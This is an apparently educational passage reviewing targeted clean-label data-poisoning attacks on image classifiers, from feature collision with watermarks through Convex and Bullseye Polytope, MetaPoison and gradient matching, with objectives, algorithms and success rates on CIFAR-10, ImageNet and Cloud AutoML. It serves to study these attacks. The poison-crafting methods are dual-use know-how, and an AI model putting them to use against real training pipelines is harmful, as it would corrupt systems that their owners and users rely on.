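where n is the number of training samples and λ is the strength of the penalty. If nλ = 0.01, one poison moves the prediction 99 percent of the way. If nλ = 1, one poison moves it halfway and nine move it 90 percent of the way. Granziol's poisons carry wrong labels, but the formula depends only on their positions and labels, so it should also apply to colliding poisons in the space of frozen features. The assumption about the clean samples favours the attacker, because a target deep inside its own class would have many of them holding its prediction in place.

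### Later tests on pretrained extractors

The perfect success rate of 2018 has not carried over to harder tests. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and fitted a new last layer to 250 pictures from each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10. One percent of the training pictures were poisons. All the targets were pictures that the clean network classified correctly at the end of training. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2 percent of the targets that the clean network had classified confidently throughout training, and on 28.4 percent of those whose classification had wavered.

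ResNet-18 has 512 features, so this last layer had 5,120 weights for 2,500 samples. This met the condition of Shafahi and colleagues, but the attack still usually failed. An inflexible last layer probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because Bullseye Polytope, a later attack that surrounds the target with poisons, succeeded on 49.8 and 94.7 percent of the same two groups. The poisons may not have come close enough to the target, since CIFAR-10 pictures are small and the attacker could change them only slightly.

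Results from Han and colleagues fit that explanation. They used 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, in a transfer-learning test where the attacker knew the pretrained extractor. Feature collision succeeded in 15 percent of trials when each pixel could change by at most 8 levels, 25 percent when the limit was 16, and 35 percent when it was 22. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the rise from three successes to seven could partly be chance. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in at least 95 percent of trials at every limit.

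The choice of target also matters. Shafahi and colleagues suggested that a target near the boundary would be easier to attack because the boundary wouldn't have to move as far. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the clean network gave the base class an average probability of 14.2 percent on targets where feature collision later succeeded and 1.2 percent on targets where it failed. An attacker who can choose among several targets therefore has much better odds than one who needs a particular picture misclassified.

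## Why full fine-tuning separates poison from target, and how a watermark prevents it

When the victim trains all the layers, the poison and the target can both move in feature space, so a collision at the start of training may not last. The collision depends on flaws in the feature extractor, which this training can correct.

Shafahi and colleagues observed this in a scaled-down version of AlexNet, a 2012 image network. It has two convolutional layers, which scan the picture with small filters, followed by three ordinary layers, the last of which receives 192 features. They first trained it on clean CIFAR-10 pictures for 200 epochs, until it correctly classified all the training pictures and 74.5 percent of the test pictures. They chose a small network because they had to retrain all its layers hundreds of times to measure success rates.

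Shafahi and colleagues then made a single poison from a frog, with an aeroplane as the target, and trained the network for ten more epochs on the clean data plus the poison. To see how the features moved, they projected them onto a plane chosen to show the gap between the classes as clearly as possible. One axis ran from the average aeroplane to the average frog, and the last layer's weights determined the other. Before the extra training, the poison and the target overlapped. Afterwards, the poison was back among the frogs, the target was still among the aeroplanes, and the boundary between the classes had hardly moved. They concluded that the network had changed the filters in its early layers so that the altered frog and the aeroplane no longer produced similar features.

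The attacker looks for a frog image that the network represents like the target. But the poison has a different label from the aeroplanes near it in feature space, so training favours features that separate it from the target. Shafahi and colleagues therefore warn that one poison may not be enough, even when the target is an extreme outlier, unlike most pictures of its class.

A simplified network shows where the separation comes from. Suppose the extractor computes a single feature, f(x) = w · x, and the last layer turns it into the score s(x) = vf(x) + c, where a positive score means "frog". As before, P is the probability of "frog" that the network gives to the poison p, and η is the step size. After a small training step on the poison, the scores of the poison and the target t change by about

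change in s(p) = η(1 − P)(f(p)² + 1 + v² p · p)

change in s(t) = η(1 − P)(f(p)f(t) + 1 + v² p · t)

The first two terms in each bracket come from the last layer and are the same for both pictures when the features collide. The third term comes from training the extractor and depends on pixels instead of features. If pixel values are measured from the average brightness, so that dark pixels are negative, p · t is close to zero for two unrelated pictures, while p · p is large. Training the extractor then raises the poison's score and hardly affects the target's, so the two separate. The tiny changes that make the features collide barely increase p · t. To increase it much, the poison has to share some of the target's pixels.

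### Blended injection

The idea of mixing one picture faintly into others came from work on backdoors. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked face recognition with a method they named *blended injection*. It replaces an ordinary photograph x with

αk + (1 − α)x

where k is a picture chosen as the key pattern and α is its share of the blend. The attacker gives every blended photograph the label of the person they want to impersonate, whoever it actually shows. At test time, the attacker blends the same pattern into a new photograph, and the network recognises it as that person.

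Chen and colleagues tested this on DeepID, a face-recognition network that they trained from scratch on video frames of 1,283 people. They blended a pattern of random noise at 20 percent into 115 poisons among hundreds of thousands of images. The attack succeeded 97.4 percent of the time when the noise was blended into the test photograph at 50 percent, but only 53.7 percent of the time at 20 percent and 1.8 percent at 10 percent. Accuracy on clean photographs stayed at 97.8 percent.

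Two of Chen and colleagues' other results come closer to a targeted attack, though both relied on wrong labels. When they gave the poisoned networks the key pattern by itself, the networks always assigned it the attacker's label, although the pattern had appeared only as an overlay during training. In another experiment, the key was a photograph of a face. Five slightly noisy copies of it, labelled as a different person, were enough for a 100 percent success rate in all ten runs.

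### Using the target as the overlay

Shafahi and colleagues replaced the key pattern with the target itself. They blended it only into pictures of the base class, so that the labels would still be right, and they added nothing to the target at test time. Each watermarked base is a weighted average of two pictures:

new base = γ × target + (1 − γ) × base

Suppose a pixel has brightness 200 in the frog picture and 50 in the aeroplane picture. At an opacity γ of 0.3, the new value is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 200 = 155. (An ownership watermark, which shows where a dataset came from, serves a different purpose.)

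The attacker first adds the watermark, then runs the collision algorithm with the watermarked frog as the base. The resulting poison contains both a faint aeroplane and the small pixel changes that move it to the target in feature space.

The watermark changes the picture far more than the collision does. At 30 percent opacity, it changes the example pixel by 45 brightness levels. If no pixel could differ from the clean frog by more than 8 levels, the opacity at that pixel could be at most 8/150, or about 5 percent. Shafahi and colleagues enforced no such bound here and argued that annotators would still label frogs with a 30 percent watermark correctly. An attacker could not use a watermark that strong under the bounds of most later tests.

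In Chen and colleagues' terms, the unaltered target is like the key pattern shown by itself. The clean-label version is harder, though, because the target aeroplane resembles many correctly labelled aeroplanes in the training set, while a pattern of random noise doesn't resemble anyone's face. Training on those aeroplanes tends to keep the target in its true class.

Shafahi and colleagues suggested but did not test another method for larger photographs. An attacker could add part of the target at a higher opacity where it would look natural, such as an aeroplane in the background of a frog photograph. To make a network mistake Bob for Alice, the attacker could add Bob to group photographs labelled "Alice".

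### Why the attack needs many different bases

Assuming that the target t and every clean frog b in the simplified network have length 1 and are unrelated, t · t = b · b = 1 and t · b = 0. With a 30 percent watermark, and ignoring the small collision changes, p · t is 0.3 and p · p is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Training the extractor on this poison therefore raises the target's frog score about half as much as the poison's. Without the watermark, training would not raise the target's score.

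The effect grows when the attacker uses several poisons. Each training step moves the extractor's weights in the direction of the sum of the poisons. Every poison contains the same faint aeroplane, so these contributions add up, while the frogs differ and reinforce one another much less. If any two frogs overlap slightly, with b<sub>i</sub> · b<sub>j</sub> = 0.1, then n poisons made from different frogs raise the target's score, relative to the score of each poison, by

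nγ / (nγ² + (1 − γ)²(1 + 0.1(n − 1)))

This counts only the effect of training the extractor.

| Poisons | Opacity | Rise in the target's score divided by rise in each poison's |
|---|---|---|
| 50 from different frogs | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.52 |
| 50 from the same frog | 30% | 0.52 |
| 10 from different frogs | 30% | 1.64 |
| 50 from different frogs | 20% | 1.73 |
| 50 from different frogs | 30% | 2.03 |

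With 50 different frogs, the target moves twice as far towards the frog class as the poisons do. Fifty poisons from the same frog are no better than one, because the frog's pixels add up just as quickly as the aeroplane's. The calculation leaves out the clean aeroplanes, which counteract the change. The advantage of 30 percent opacity over 20 also depends on how much the frogs are assumed to overlap. With no overlap, 20 percent would do better.

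Shafahi and colleagues give a similar explanation in terms of features. To resist the attack, the network has to learn features that separate every poison from the target while keeping the target among the aeroplanes. A network of moderate size fails to do this when the poisons come from many frogs, and the target moves along with the poisons. If they all come from one frog, the network can learn to recognise that frog despite the small changes. Shafahi and colleagues compare this case to adversarial training, which makes a network more robust to small alterations.

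The collision is still necessary because of the factor 1 − P. A clean network would probably recognise a frog with a faint watermark as a frog, so P would be close to 1 and training on the picture would change the network very little. The collision makes the network misclassify the poison at first, so training on it has a strong effect. Chen and colleagues did not need collisions because their wrong labels had the same effect.

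In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) measured how strongly overlaid pictures affect training. They laid pictures of coats over pictures of dresses at various opacities and kept the label "dress". These poisons had larger gradients on average than clean pictures, so they moved the weights further. The difference was greater when they retrained a network that had already learned the clean data than when they trained a simpler model from scratch. They explain that clean pictures have small gradients in the retrained network because it already fits them.

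Hong and colleagues use "feature collision" more broadly, for any poison that teaches a network the opposite of what it learns from clean data. They contrast it with "feature insertion", which teaches the network to associate an additional feature with the attacker's label. They class *Poison Frogs* as both. This fits the watermarked version well, because the faint aeroplane is a feature that clean frogs lack.

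### Results on CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of poisons from 1 to 70 and attacked 30 randomly chosen targets at each setting. They made each poison from a random picture of the base class and again trained all the layers for ten epochs, starting from the pretrained network. The success rate rose with the number of poisons and was higher at 30 percent opacity than at 20 percent. At 30 percent opacity, 50 poisons (0.1 percent of the training set) caused the network to classify about 60 percent of the target birds as dogs. With only 30 targets, the true rate could well be ten percentage points higher or lower.

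The attack was somewhat less successful at making the network classify aeroplanes as frogs, succeeding on 53 percent of randomly chosen aeroplanes with 50 poisons. Shafahi and colleagues then attacked the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, and succeeded on 70 percent. They had expected outliers to be easier targets because few training pictures of the same class lie nearby. But if the 53 percent means 16 of 30 targets, the difference could easily be due to chance.

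Later experiments give stronger evidence that the choice of target matters. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how consistently the networks classified each test picture during training. They then tested gradient matching, a later attack that works on networks trained from scratch. The attack succeeded in 47 percent of trials on the aeroplanes that the clean networks had classified most consistently, compared with 94 percent on those classified least consistently.

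A network's final confidence, which Shafahi and colleagues used to choose their outliers, can be a poor guide to which pictures are easiest to attack when the network classifies them all confidently. Xu and colleagues tried to make networks classify two groups of aeroplane pictures as birds. Clean networks had an average confidence of 99.85 percent on the first group and 99.99 percent on the second, yet the attack succeeded in 47 percent of trials on the first and 91 percent on the second. Networks had classified the second group less consistently during training. An attacker who can train their own clean networks could therefore choose a better target from the training history than from final confidence alone.

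### Removing one technique at a time

Shafahi and colleagues tested which parts of the attack were necessary by running it on one aeroplane in full and then with one technique left out at a time. The clean network classified this image as an aeroplane with about 70 percent probability. The full attack, which used 50 frogs made from different base images, with watermarks and optimised collisions, succeeded. The attack failed when all 50 poisons were made from one frog, when there were no optimised collisions, and when there were no watermarks.

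These results agree with the simplified calculation, but they come from a single target. The full attack succeeds on only about half of randomly chosen aeroplanes, so a single failure doesn't prove that leaving out a technique caused it. The experiment also can't show how far the success rate falls without each technique.

The evidence is strongest for the watermark's role. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) compared a new attack with feature collision under the same fine-tuning conditions and on the same two pairs of classes, and reported that feature collision failed without the watermark. Huang and Tom Goldstein worked on both *MetaPoison* and *Poison Frogs*, so this is not a fully independent check.

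Other attacks can succeed without a watermark. MetaPoison, which chooses the pixel changes by simulating a few steps of the victim's training, did so in the same comparison. In the published NIPS 2018 reviews of *Poison Frogs*, one reviewer wrote that the earlier StingRay attack had also succeeded without watermarking, although its poisons had to fill a large share of each batch. However, Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, describes StingRay as using the same watermarking technique. Qiu also lists watermarking and clean-label attacks as separate categories, but the watermarked poisons in *Poison Frogs* belong in both.

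### A moving target and a stationary boundary

A successful watermarked attack works differently from an attack on a frozen extractor. In last-layer retraining, one poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, while the target stayed in place. In full fine-tuning, 50 poisons rotated it by only a fraction of a degree, and the target moved with the poisons from the aeroplanes to the frogs. In the successful run on a single aeroplane, most of this movement happened in the first epoch.

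Huang and colleagues found that a target can also cross the boundary without a collision. In one successful attack with five MetaPoison images, the poisons did not overlap the target at the start or even lie among pictures of its true class, yet fine-tuning moved the target into the base class. They also trained a network from scratch with 50 poisons and examined each layer. The poisons lay with pictures of the target's true class in the earlier layers, and moved with the target to the base class only in the final set of features. This fits the idea that the network fails to separate the poisons from the target because they share low-level features, although these poisons had no watermark.

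It is less certain how much of the contrast comes from training all the layers. The NIPS reviewer called the evidence weak because Shafahi and colleagues had used a different network and dataset in each setting, and asked them to compare both kinds of training on CIFAR-10. The training settings also differed. In the dog-and-fish experiment, the last layer started from random values and trained with a learning rate (the step size) of 0.01. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it started from trained weights and the learning rate was about 540 times smaller. These settings may explain some of the difference in how far the boundary turned.

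The two last layers also differed in how easily they could fit a poison. The dog-and-fish layer had more weights than training samples, whereas the small AlexNet's last layer had 192 × 10 = 1,920 weights for about 50,000 training pictures. Even if the victim had frozen the rest of the AlexNet, its last layer might not have been able to fit the poison, so a single collision could still have failed.

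The fine-tuning was unusual because the victim continued training on the same CIFAR-10 pictures the network had already learned, with the poisons added. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe this as "not really transfer learning in the usual sense". A victim normally fine-tunes a network on new data, and learning the new classes can change the features much more. This could undo the collision before the poisons have much effect on the target.

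Huang and colleagues also tried feature-collision poisons on networks trained from scratch, with dogs as the base class and birds as the targets. None of the attacks succeeded, however many poisons they used.

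## Poisons for networks the attacker cannot see

An attacker who cannot see the victim's network has to make the poisons using surrogate models, and a collision in a surrogate's feature space may not hold in the victim's.

The obvious remedy is to make every poison collide with the target in several surrogate models at once. Zhu and colleagues tried this by minimising

Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> ‖f<sub>i</sub>(p<sub>j</sub>) − f<sub>i</sub>(t)‖² / ‖f<sub>i</sub>(t)‖²

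where f<sub>i</sub> is the feature extractor of surrogate i and p<sub>j</sub> is the j-th poison. Dividing by the squared length of the target's features prevents a network with large feature values from dominating the sum.

Each extra surrogate adds more conditions for the same few pixels to meet. With 18 surrogates of 512 features each, every poison has to match 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers, but a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values to adjust. The algorithm often draws the target into the poison, since a picture that looks like the target has similar features in every network. When Zhu and colleagues tried to get a photograph of a fish classified as a hook, one of the altered hooks showed the fish's tail and another showed almost the whole fish, which an annotator might well notice. Even a good match on all the surrogates doesn't guarantee a match on the victim's network, which was not among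 them.

### Surrounding the target

Zhu and colleagues' own attack, *Convex Polytope*, relaxes the collision requirement. The poisons can be some distance from the target in feature space, as long as they surround it.

More precisely, the target should lie in the *convex hull* of the poisons, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The convex hull of two points is the line segment between them, and that of three points is usually a triangle. With more points it is a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

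If a last layer gives all the poisons the base label, it also gives that label to every point in their convex hull. The proof takes three steps:

1. For any other class, let s(z) be the base-class score of a point z in feature space minus that class's score. Both scores are weighted sums plus constants, so s(z) = w · z + c for some w and c.
2. Let the target's features be z = c<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + … + c<sub>k</sub>z<sub>k</sub>, where z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>k</sub> are the poisons' features and the weights c<sub>j</sub> add up to 1. Then s(z) = c<sub>1</sub>s(z<sub>1</sub>) + … + c<sub>k</sub>s(z<sub>k</sub>), because the constant c is multiplied by a total weight of 1.
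3. Every s(z<sub>j</sub>) is positive, since the layer gives each poison the base label. A weighted average of positive numbers is positive, so the base class also beats the other class at the target. The same holds for every other class.

For example, a target at (2, 3) is halfway between poisons at (1, 4) and (3, 2). If the score is s(x, y) = y − 0.4x, the poisons score 3.6 and 0.8, and the target scores their average, 2.2. The maximum-margin classifier trained on the two poisons and the four clean samples from the earlier example would use this score. It classifies all four clean samples correctly and puts the target in the base class.

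In the earlier example, the line x = 1.5 could separate the single poison at (1, 3) from the target. The same line separates the new poison at (1, 4) from the target but leaves the one at (3, 2) on the target's side. No straight line can have both new poisons on one side and the target on the other, even though each is farther from the target (1.41) than the old poison was (1).

Conversely, if the target lies outside the hull, some linear classifier classifies every poison as the attacker wants and still assigns the target to its true class. Let u be the point of the hull nearest to the target. One such classifier has a flat boundary halfway between u and the target, at right angles to the line joining them. If a poison were on the target's side of this boundary, moving from u towards that poison would lead to a point of the hull closer to the target than u, which is impossible. The attack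 is therefore guaranteed to work against every linear classifier that classifies the poisons as the attacker wants if and only if the target lies inside the hull.

This guarantee rarely applies exactly to an unseen network. Five points span at most four dimensions, so their hull has no volume in a 512-dimensional space, and the target will almost never lie precisely inside it once the features change. In practice, it matters that the target lies close to the hull. Zhu and colleagues argue that the polytope still has the advantage over a single point, because more points lie close to it. Suppose the features are two-dimensional and the attack tolerates a target up to 0.5 from the hull. If two poisons collide at one point, the target can be anywhere in a disc of area 0.79, but if they are at (1, 4) and (3, 2), it can be anywhere within 0.5 of the segment between them, an area of 3.61.

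### How Convex Polytope makes its poisons

With m surrogates and k poisons, the attacker minimises

½ Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖f<sub>i</sub>(t) − Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>ij</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(p<sub>j</sub>)‖² / ‖f<sub>i</sub>(t)‖²

over the poisons p<sub>j</sub> and the weights c<sub>ij</sub>. The weights for each surrogate must be non-negative and add up to 1, and no pixel may differ from the base image by more than ε. Each surrogate has its own weights, so the target may sit in a different part of the hull in each network.

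This makes the conditions easier to meet. In the example with 18 surrogates, the five poisons now have to meet the 9,216 conditions jointly, with 15,360 pixel values to adjust between them. Zhu and colleagues found almost no visible patterns of the target in the resulting pictures.

The algorithm alternates between the two sets of unknowns:

1. Start with the base images and equal weights.
2. Keep the poisons fixed and find the best weights for each surrogate. This uses forward-backward splitting, the method that Shafahi and colleagues used for collisions. Here the forward step reduces the distance to the target, and the backward step moves the weights to the nearest non-negative values that add up to 1.
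3. Keep the weights fixed and take one gradient step on the pixels of all the poisons.
4. Clip any pixel that has moved by more than ε, then return to step 2.

Zhu and colleagues reasoned that finding the weights would take little computation, since there are only five for each network, while every pixel step requires a pass through all the surrogates. They allowed up to 4,000 rounds.

Zhu and colleagues also used *dropout* to get more variety from a limited number of surrogates. Dropout switches off each of a network's internal units at random with some probability q and multiplies the outputs of the rest by 1/(1 − q) to keep the average the same. It is normally used to prevent overfitting during training, but they left it on while making the poisons, so every round used slightly different versions of the surrogates. The poisons had to work on many random variants, but only the original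 networks had to be kept in memory.

If the victim trains all the layers, the feature extractor changes and the polytope may no longer enclose the target. Zhu and colleagues therefore split each surrogate network into blocks and summed the objective over the features from each block. The poisons then surround the target at several depths.

### Results against unseen networks

The tests used CIFAR-10. The victims had pretrained their networks on 48,000 images and then trained on 500 others, 50 from each class. Five of the 500 were poisons made from ships, and the attacker wanted a frog classified as a ship. Zhu and colleagues repeated this for 50 different frogs, with a perturbation bound of ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 brightness levels. Most later tests used a bound of 8 levels, about a third as large.

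The 18 surrogates came from six network designs, each trained with three dropout rates. Of the eight victim networks, six had the same designs as the surrogates but different weights, and two had designs the attacker had not used. When only the last layer of each victim was retrained, feature collision succeeded on at most 50 percent of the frogs against each victim. Convex Polytope approached or exceeded 50 percent in most cases.

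In full fine-tuning, the attack almost never succeeded when the poisons surrounded the target only in the last layer's features. When they surrounded it in several layers, and were crafted using 12 surrogate networks from four designs, the attack succeeded more than 60 percent of the time against networks that shared a design with a surrogate. It remained very difficult against GoogLeNet, whose architecture differs most from the surrogates'.

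Zhu and colleagues chose training settings that would make the victim fit all 500 images, which helped the attacker because the guarantee does not cover a victim that misclassifies some of the poisons. They justified this choice by pointing out that networks often keep improving on new data after they have fitted their training set. In the main experiment, the attacker also trained the surrogates on the same 48,000 images as the victim.

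### Moving the target to the centre

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) identified a weakness in this method in *Bullseye Polytope*. Once the target enters the hull, the objective is zero, so nothing pushes the target further in. It tends to stop near the edge, where a small change in feature space can put it outside again.

In the plane, poisons at (1, 4) and (2.1, 2.9) would satisfy Convex Polytope just as well as the original pair, since the target at (2, 3) still lies on the segment between them. But if the target were 0.15 further towards the second poison in the victim's network, it would pass that poison and leave the segment. With the original pair, it would have to move more than 1.41 in that direction to leave the segment.

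Bullseye Polytope therefore fixes all the weights at 1/k and minimises

½ Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖f<sub>i</sub>(t) − (1/k) Σ<sub>j</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(p<sub>j</sub>)‖² / ‖f<sub>i</sub>(t)‖²

This brings the average of the poisons' features to the target, though the individual poisons can remain far away. Feature collision is stricter because it requires each poison to match the target, although Zhu and colleagues had described equal weights as a special case that amounts to feature collision.

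Aghakhani and colleagues ran the attack with nine other sets of fixed weights to check that the central position mattered, not just fixing the weights. The attack generally worked better when the weights were more even, especially against network designs the attacker had not used. They measured evenness by entropy, which peaks at 2.32 when five weights are equal. The entropy of Convex Polytope's weights averaged about 1.70, roughly the value for three equally weighted poisons, so some of its five poisons contributed little.

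Fixing the weights also removes the slowest step, the search for weights. Zhu and colleagues had expected this search to take little computation, but Aghakhani and colleagues found that it took about 15 of the 17 hours Convex Polytope needed to make five poisons on a graphics processor. The table gives average times in minutes for a single target.

| Victim's training | Rounds | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope | Bullseye, three dropout draws |
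|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 4,000 | 1,002 | 47 | 88 |
| All layers | 1,500 | 1,180 | 15 | 98 |

The last column shows a variant of Bullseye Polytope that averages each poison's features over three random dropout draws in every round. Dropout makes Bullseye Polytope's objective fluctuate more than Convex Polytope's, and averaging steadies it. This variant's success rate was 7.44 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's for last-layer retraining and 26.75 points higher for full fine-tuning. Without the extra draws, the gain for full fine-tuning was 18.25 points. The 7.44-point gain is averaged over all rounds of the attack, so it partly reflects Bullseye Polytope's faster improvement.

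The difference in speed affects which attacks researchers study. Xu and colleagues left Convex Polytope out of their 2025 comparison because each run took more than an hour on a newer processor, compared with 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope and 40 seconds for feature collision.

### What limits the polytope attacks

Surrounding the target helps much less when the attacker doesn't have the victim's pretraining data. Aghakhani and colleagues trained the surrogates and the victims on separate halves of the pretraining images, and the success rates of Bullseye Polytope and Convex Polytope both fell to 20 to 25 percent, with hardly any difference between them. When half of the images were shared, Bullseye Polytope still outperformed Convex Polytope by 6 to 9 points. Zhu and colleagues had concluded from a similar test that their attack might remain powerful without the training data. It still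 succeeded on some networks, but the drop that Aghakhani and colleagues measured is substantial.

More poisons make the attack succeed more often, but larger pixel changes help only up to a point. In a shorter, 800-round version of the attack on the last layer, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 28 percent of the time with three poisons, 42.5 percent with five and 57.75 percent with ten. With five poisons, raising ε, the limit on pixel changes, from 0.01 to 0.03 increased the success rate from 4.5 to 33 percent, and raising it to 0.1 gave 42.5 percent. Raising it to 0.3 added less than one percentage point.

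Aghakhani and colleagues found that when the attack failed, the victim's training set usually contained clean samples of the true class very close to the target. The retrained network then gave the target its correct label, and often gave a few of the poisons that label too. With five poisons, the victim networks assigned the base label to only 84 percent of the poisons, so the first condition of the guarantee often failed as well. Additional poisons can outnumber the clean neighbours, which larger pixel changes cannot remove.

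An attacker may also want an object to be misclassified in any photograph, not just one. A camera rarely captures the same car twice from the same angle, so a poison made for a single picture might be useless in practice. Aghakhani and colleagues replaced f<sub>i</sub>(t) in the objective with the average features of several pictures of the object. They tried to get cars classified as frogs, using photographs of each car rotating through a full circle. When the victim retrained only the last layer, an attack using five views of a car, 72 degrees apart, succeeded on 49.56 percent of the views that the attacker had not used, over 16 percentage points more than with one view. The attack still needed only five poisons. The experiment included only the 14 cars, out of 20 in the collection, that the clean networks classified correctly more than 90 percent of the time.

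### Simulating the victim's training

The polytope attacks, like feature collision, rely on a pretrained extractor that changes little. To attack a network trained from scratch, the attacker can state the goal directly. Let Δ be the changes to the poisons' pixels and θ all the weights of the network. The attacker wants to minimise

L(t, base class; θ*(Δ))

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the given label, and

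θ*(Δ) = argmin<sub>θ</sub> (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> L(x<sub>i</sub> + Δ<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>; θ)

is the network that the victim gets by training on all N samples, poisons included. Δ<sub>i</sub> is zero for clean samples and within the pixel bound for poisons. This is a *bilevel* problem, because one minimisation contains another. The attacker chooses the pixels, but the success of that choice depends on a training run that the victim carries out afterwards.

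In principle, the attacker could use gradients here too. A small change to one pixel changes the first training step and, through it, every later step, and the chain rule can trace this effect to the end of training. In 2017, Luis Muñoz-González and others did this for simple models but failed with deep networks, and took this as a sign that deep networks resist poisoning better.

In MetaPoison, an attack by Huang and colleagues, the attacker takes a partly trained surrogate, simulates only two training steps on data that includes the poisons, and computes how to change the poisons' pixels to lower the loss on the target after those steps. Poisons made on a single surrogate worked only for that network at that stage of training. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates, each at a different stage, and averaged over them. Between updates to the poisons, they trained every surrogate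 for one more epoch and restarted it from random weights when it reached the end of its schedule.

MetaPoison succeeded in 40 to 90 percent of trials on networks trained from scratch with poisons making up 1 percent of CIFAR-10, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Poisons made on ResNet20 had over 70 percent success on two other designs, but poisons made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. MetaPoison also worked on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its network and training method from the user, where more than 15 percent of attempts succeeded with 0.5 percent of the data poisoned. The pixel bound was 8 levels, but MetaPoison could also shift the colours of the whole picture slightly, which collision attacks did not do.

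Because MetaPoison optimizes the attacker's goal directly, the poisons don't have to belong to the class the attacker wants the target assigned to. Huang and colleagues spread poisons over all ten classes and got target birds classified as a chosen class about 40 to 50 percent of the time, although this required poisoning 10 percent of the training data.

### Matching the gradient instead of the features

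The clean-label condition keeps the attacker from adding the target to the training set with the wrong label. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) imitates the effect of doing so through *gradient matching*, which shapes the poisons so that training on them changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would.

Let g<sub>t</sub> be the gradient of the loss on the target with the base label, taken with respect to all the network's weights, and let g<sub>p</sub> be the sum of the gradients on the poisons with their correct labels. If the victim takes a small training step of size η on the poisons, the loss on the mislabelled target changes by about

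−η g<sub>t</sub> · g<sub>p</sub> = −η ‖g<sub>t</sub>‖ ‖g<sub>p</sub>‖ cos(g<sub>t</sub>, g<sub>p</sub>)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. When it is positive, the victim's training step brings the network closer to misclassifying the target.

Ideally the two gradients would match in length as well as direction at every point of the training run. Their lengths vary too much during training for this to be feasible, so Geiping and colleagues match only the direction, by minimising

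B(Δ) = 1 − cos(g<sub>t</sub>, g<sub>p</sub>)

For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have different lengths but the same direction, so B = 0. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and B = 0.04.

Feature collision can be seen as a limited form of gradient matching. A colliding poison has the same gradient as the mislabelled target in the last layer, but not necessarily in the earlier ones. Gradient matching covers all the layers, so the poisons don't need to collide with the target.

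The attacker starts with a clean pretrained network and makes small random changes to the chosen base images. The algorithm randomly shifts, crops and sometimes flips each image, computes B, and adjusts the pixels to reduce B, keeping the changes within the bound. It does this 250 times. The attacker runs the whole process from eight random starting points and keeps the poisons with the lowest B. Unlike MetaPoison, this method needs only one network and no simulated training steps, and it processes only the images to be poisoned.

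The random shifts and flips matter because victims commonly use them in training, as *data augmentation*. On CIFAR-10, with 1 percent of the data poisoned and a bound of 16 levels, the attack succeeded in every trial when the victim did not augment the data. When the victim used augmentation that the attacker had not allowed for, the success rate was 32.5 percent. It rose to 91.25 percent when the attacker included the same transformations while making the poisons.

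The attacker aligns the gradients at only one setting of the weights, while the victim's network starts from random weights and passes through many others. Geiping and colleagues proved that the loss on the mislabelled target keeps falling if the alignment persists and the steps are small enough. They could not prove that the alignment persists, so they measured it. The average cosine between the gradients stayed positive throughout training in a poisoned network. In a clean network, it was positive only in the first phase and then became negative, so ordinary training worked against the attacker.

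### How well gradient matching worked

To compare the objectives, Geiping and colleagues replaced B with the objective of feature collision or Bullseye Polytope and kept the rest of their method fixed. They ran the full version of MetaPoison. The victim networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent of the data poisoned. Each percentage covers ten targets, with eight newly trained networks per target.

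| Objective | Six-layer network, bound of 32 levels | ResNet-18, bound of 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |

Feature collision worked on the shallow network trained from scratch, where Huang and colleagues had recorded no successes in their own tests. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the bound of 32 levels is large and the collision attack also benefited here from the simulated augmentation. On the deeper ResNet-18, both feature-based attacks almost always failed. With only ten targets, the smaller differences in the table are uncertain, but the gap on ResNet-18 between gradient matching and the collision attacks is too large to be chance.

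Gradient matching was also the first of these attacks to work on networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset of more than a million photographs. With 0.05 percent of the images poisoned and a bound of 8 levels, it succeeded against ResNet-18 in 80 percent of trials. Making the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need over 500 days. Their test on Cloud AutoML was less conclusive. With one target and a bound of 32 levels, the service gave the target the attacker's label in one of five runs, though that label was in the top five every time.

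Poisons still worked less well against an unfamiliar network design. In a standard benchmark with a bound of 8 levels, poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45 percent of trials against that design and 8 percent against VGG11. When the attacker used six surrogates that included two VGG11 networks, success against VGG11 rose to 35 percent. An attacker who can guess the likely designs can therefore cover several of them with one set of poisons, but this result doesn't show that the poisons would transfer to a design missing from the surrogates.

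Success also varies between targets. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to target 100 aeroplane images, with each of the other nine classes in turn as the base class, and trained eight networks from scratch for each combination. The average success rate was 78.94 percent. The attack succeeded all eight times in 59 percent of the combinations, but less than 40 percent of the time in 17 percent of them. Their attacker knew the victim's network design, training method and clean data, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an outsider could expect.

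### Later attacks

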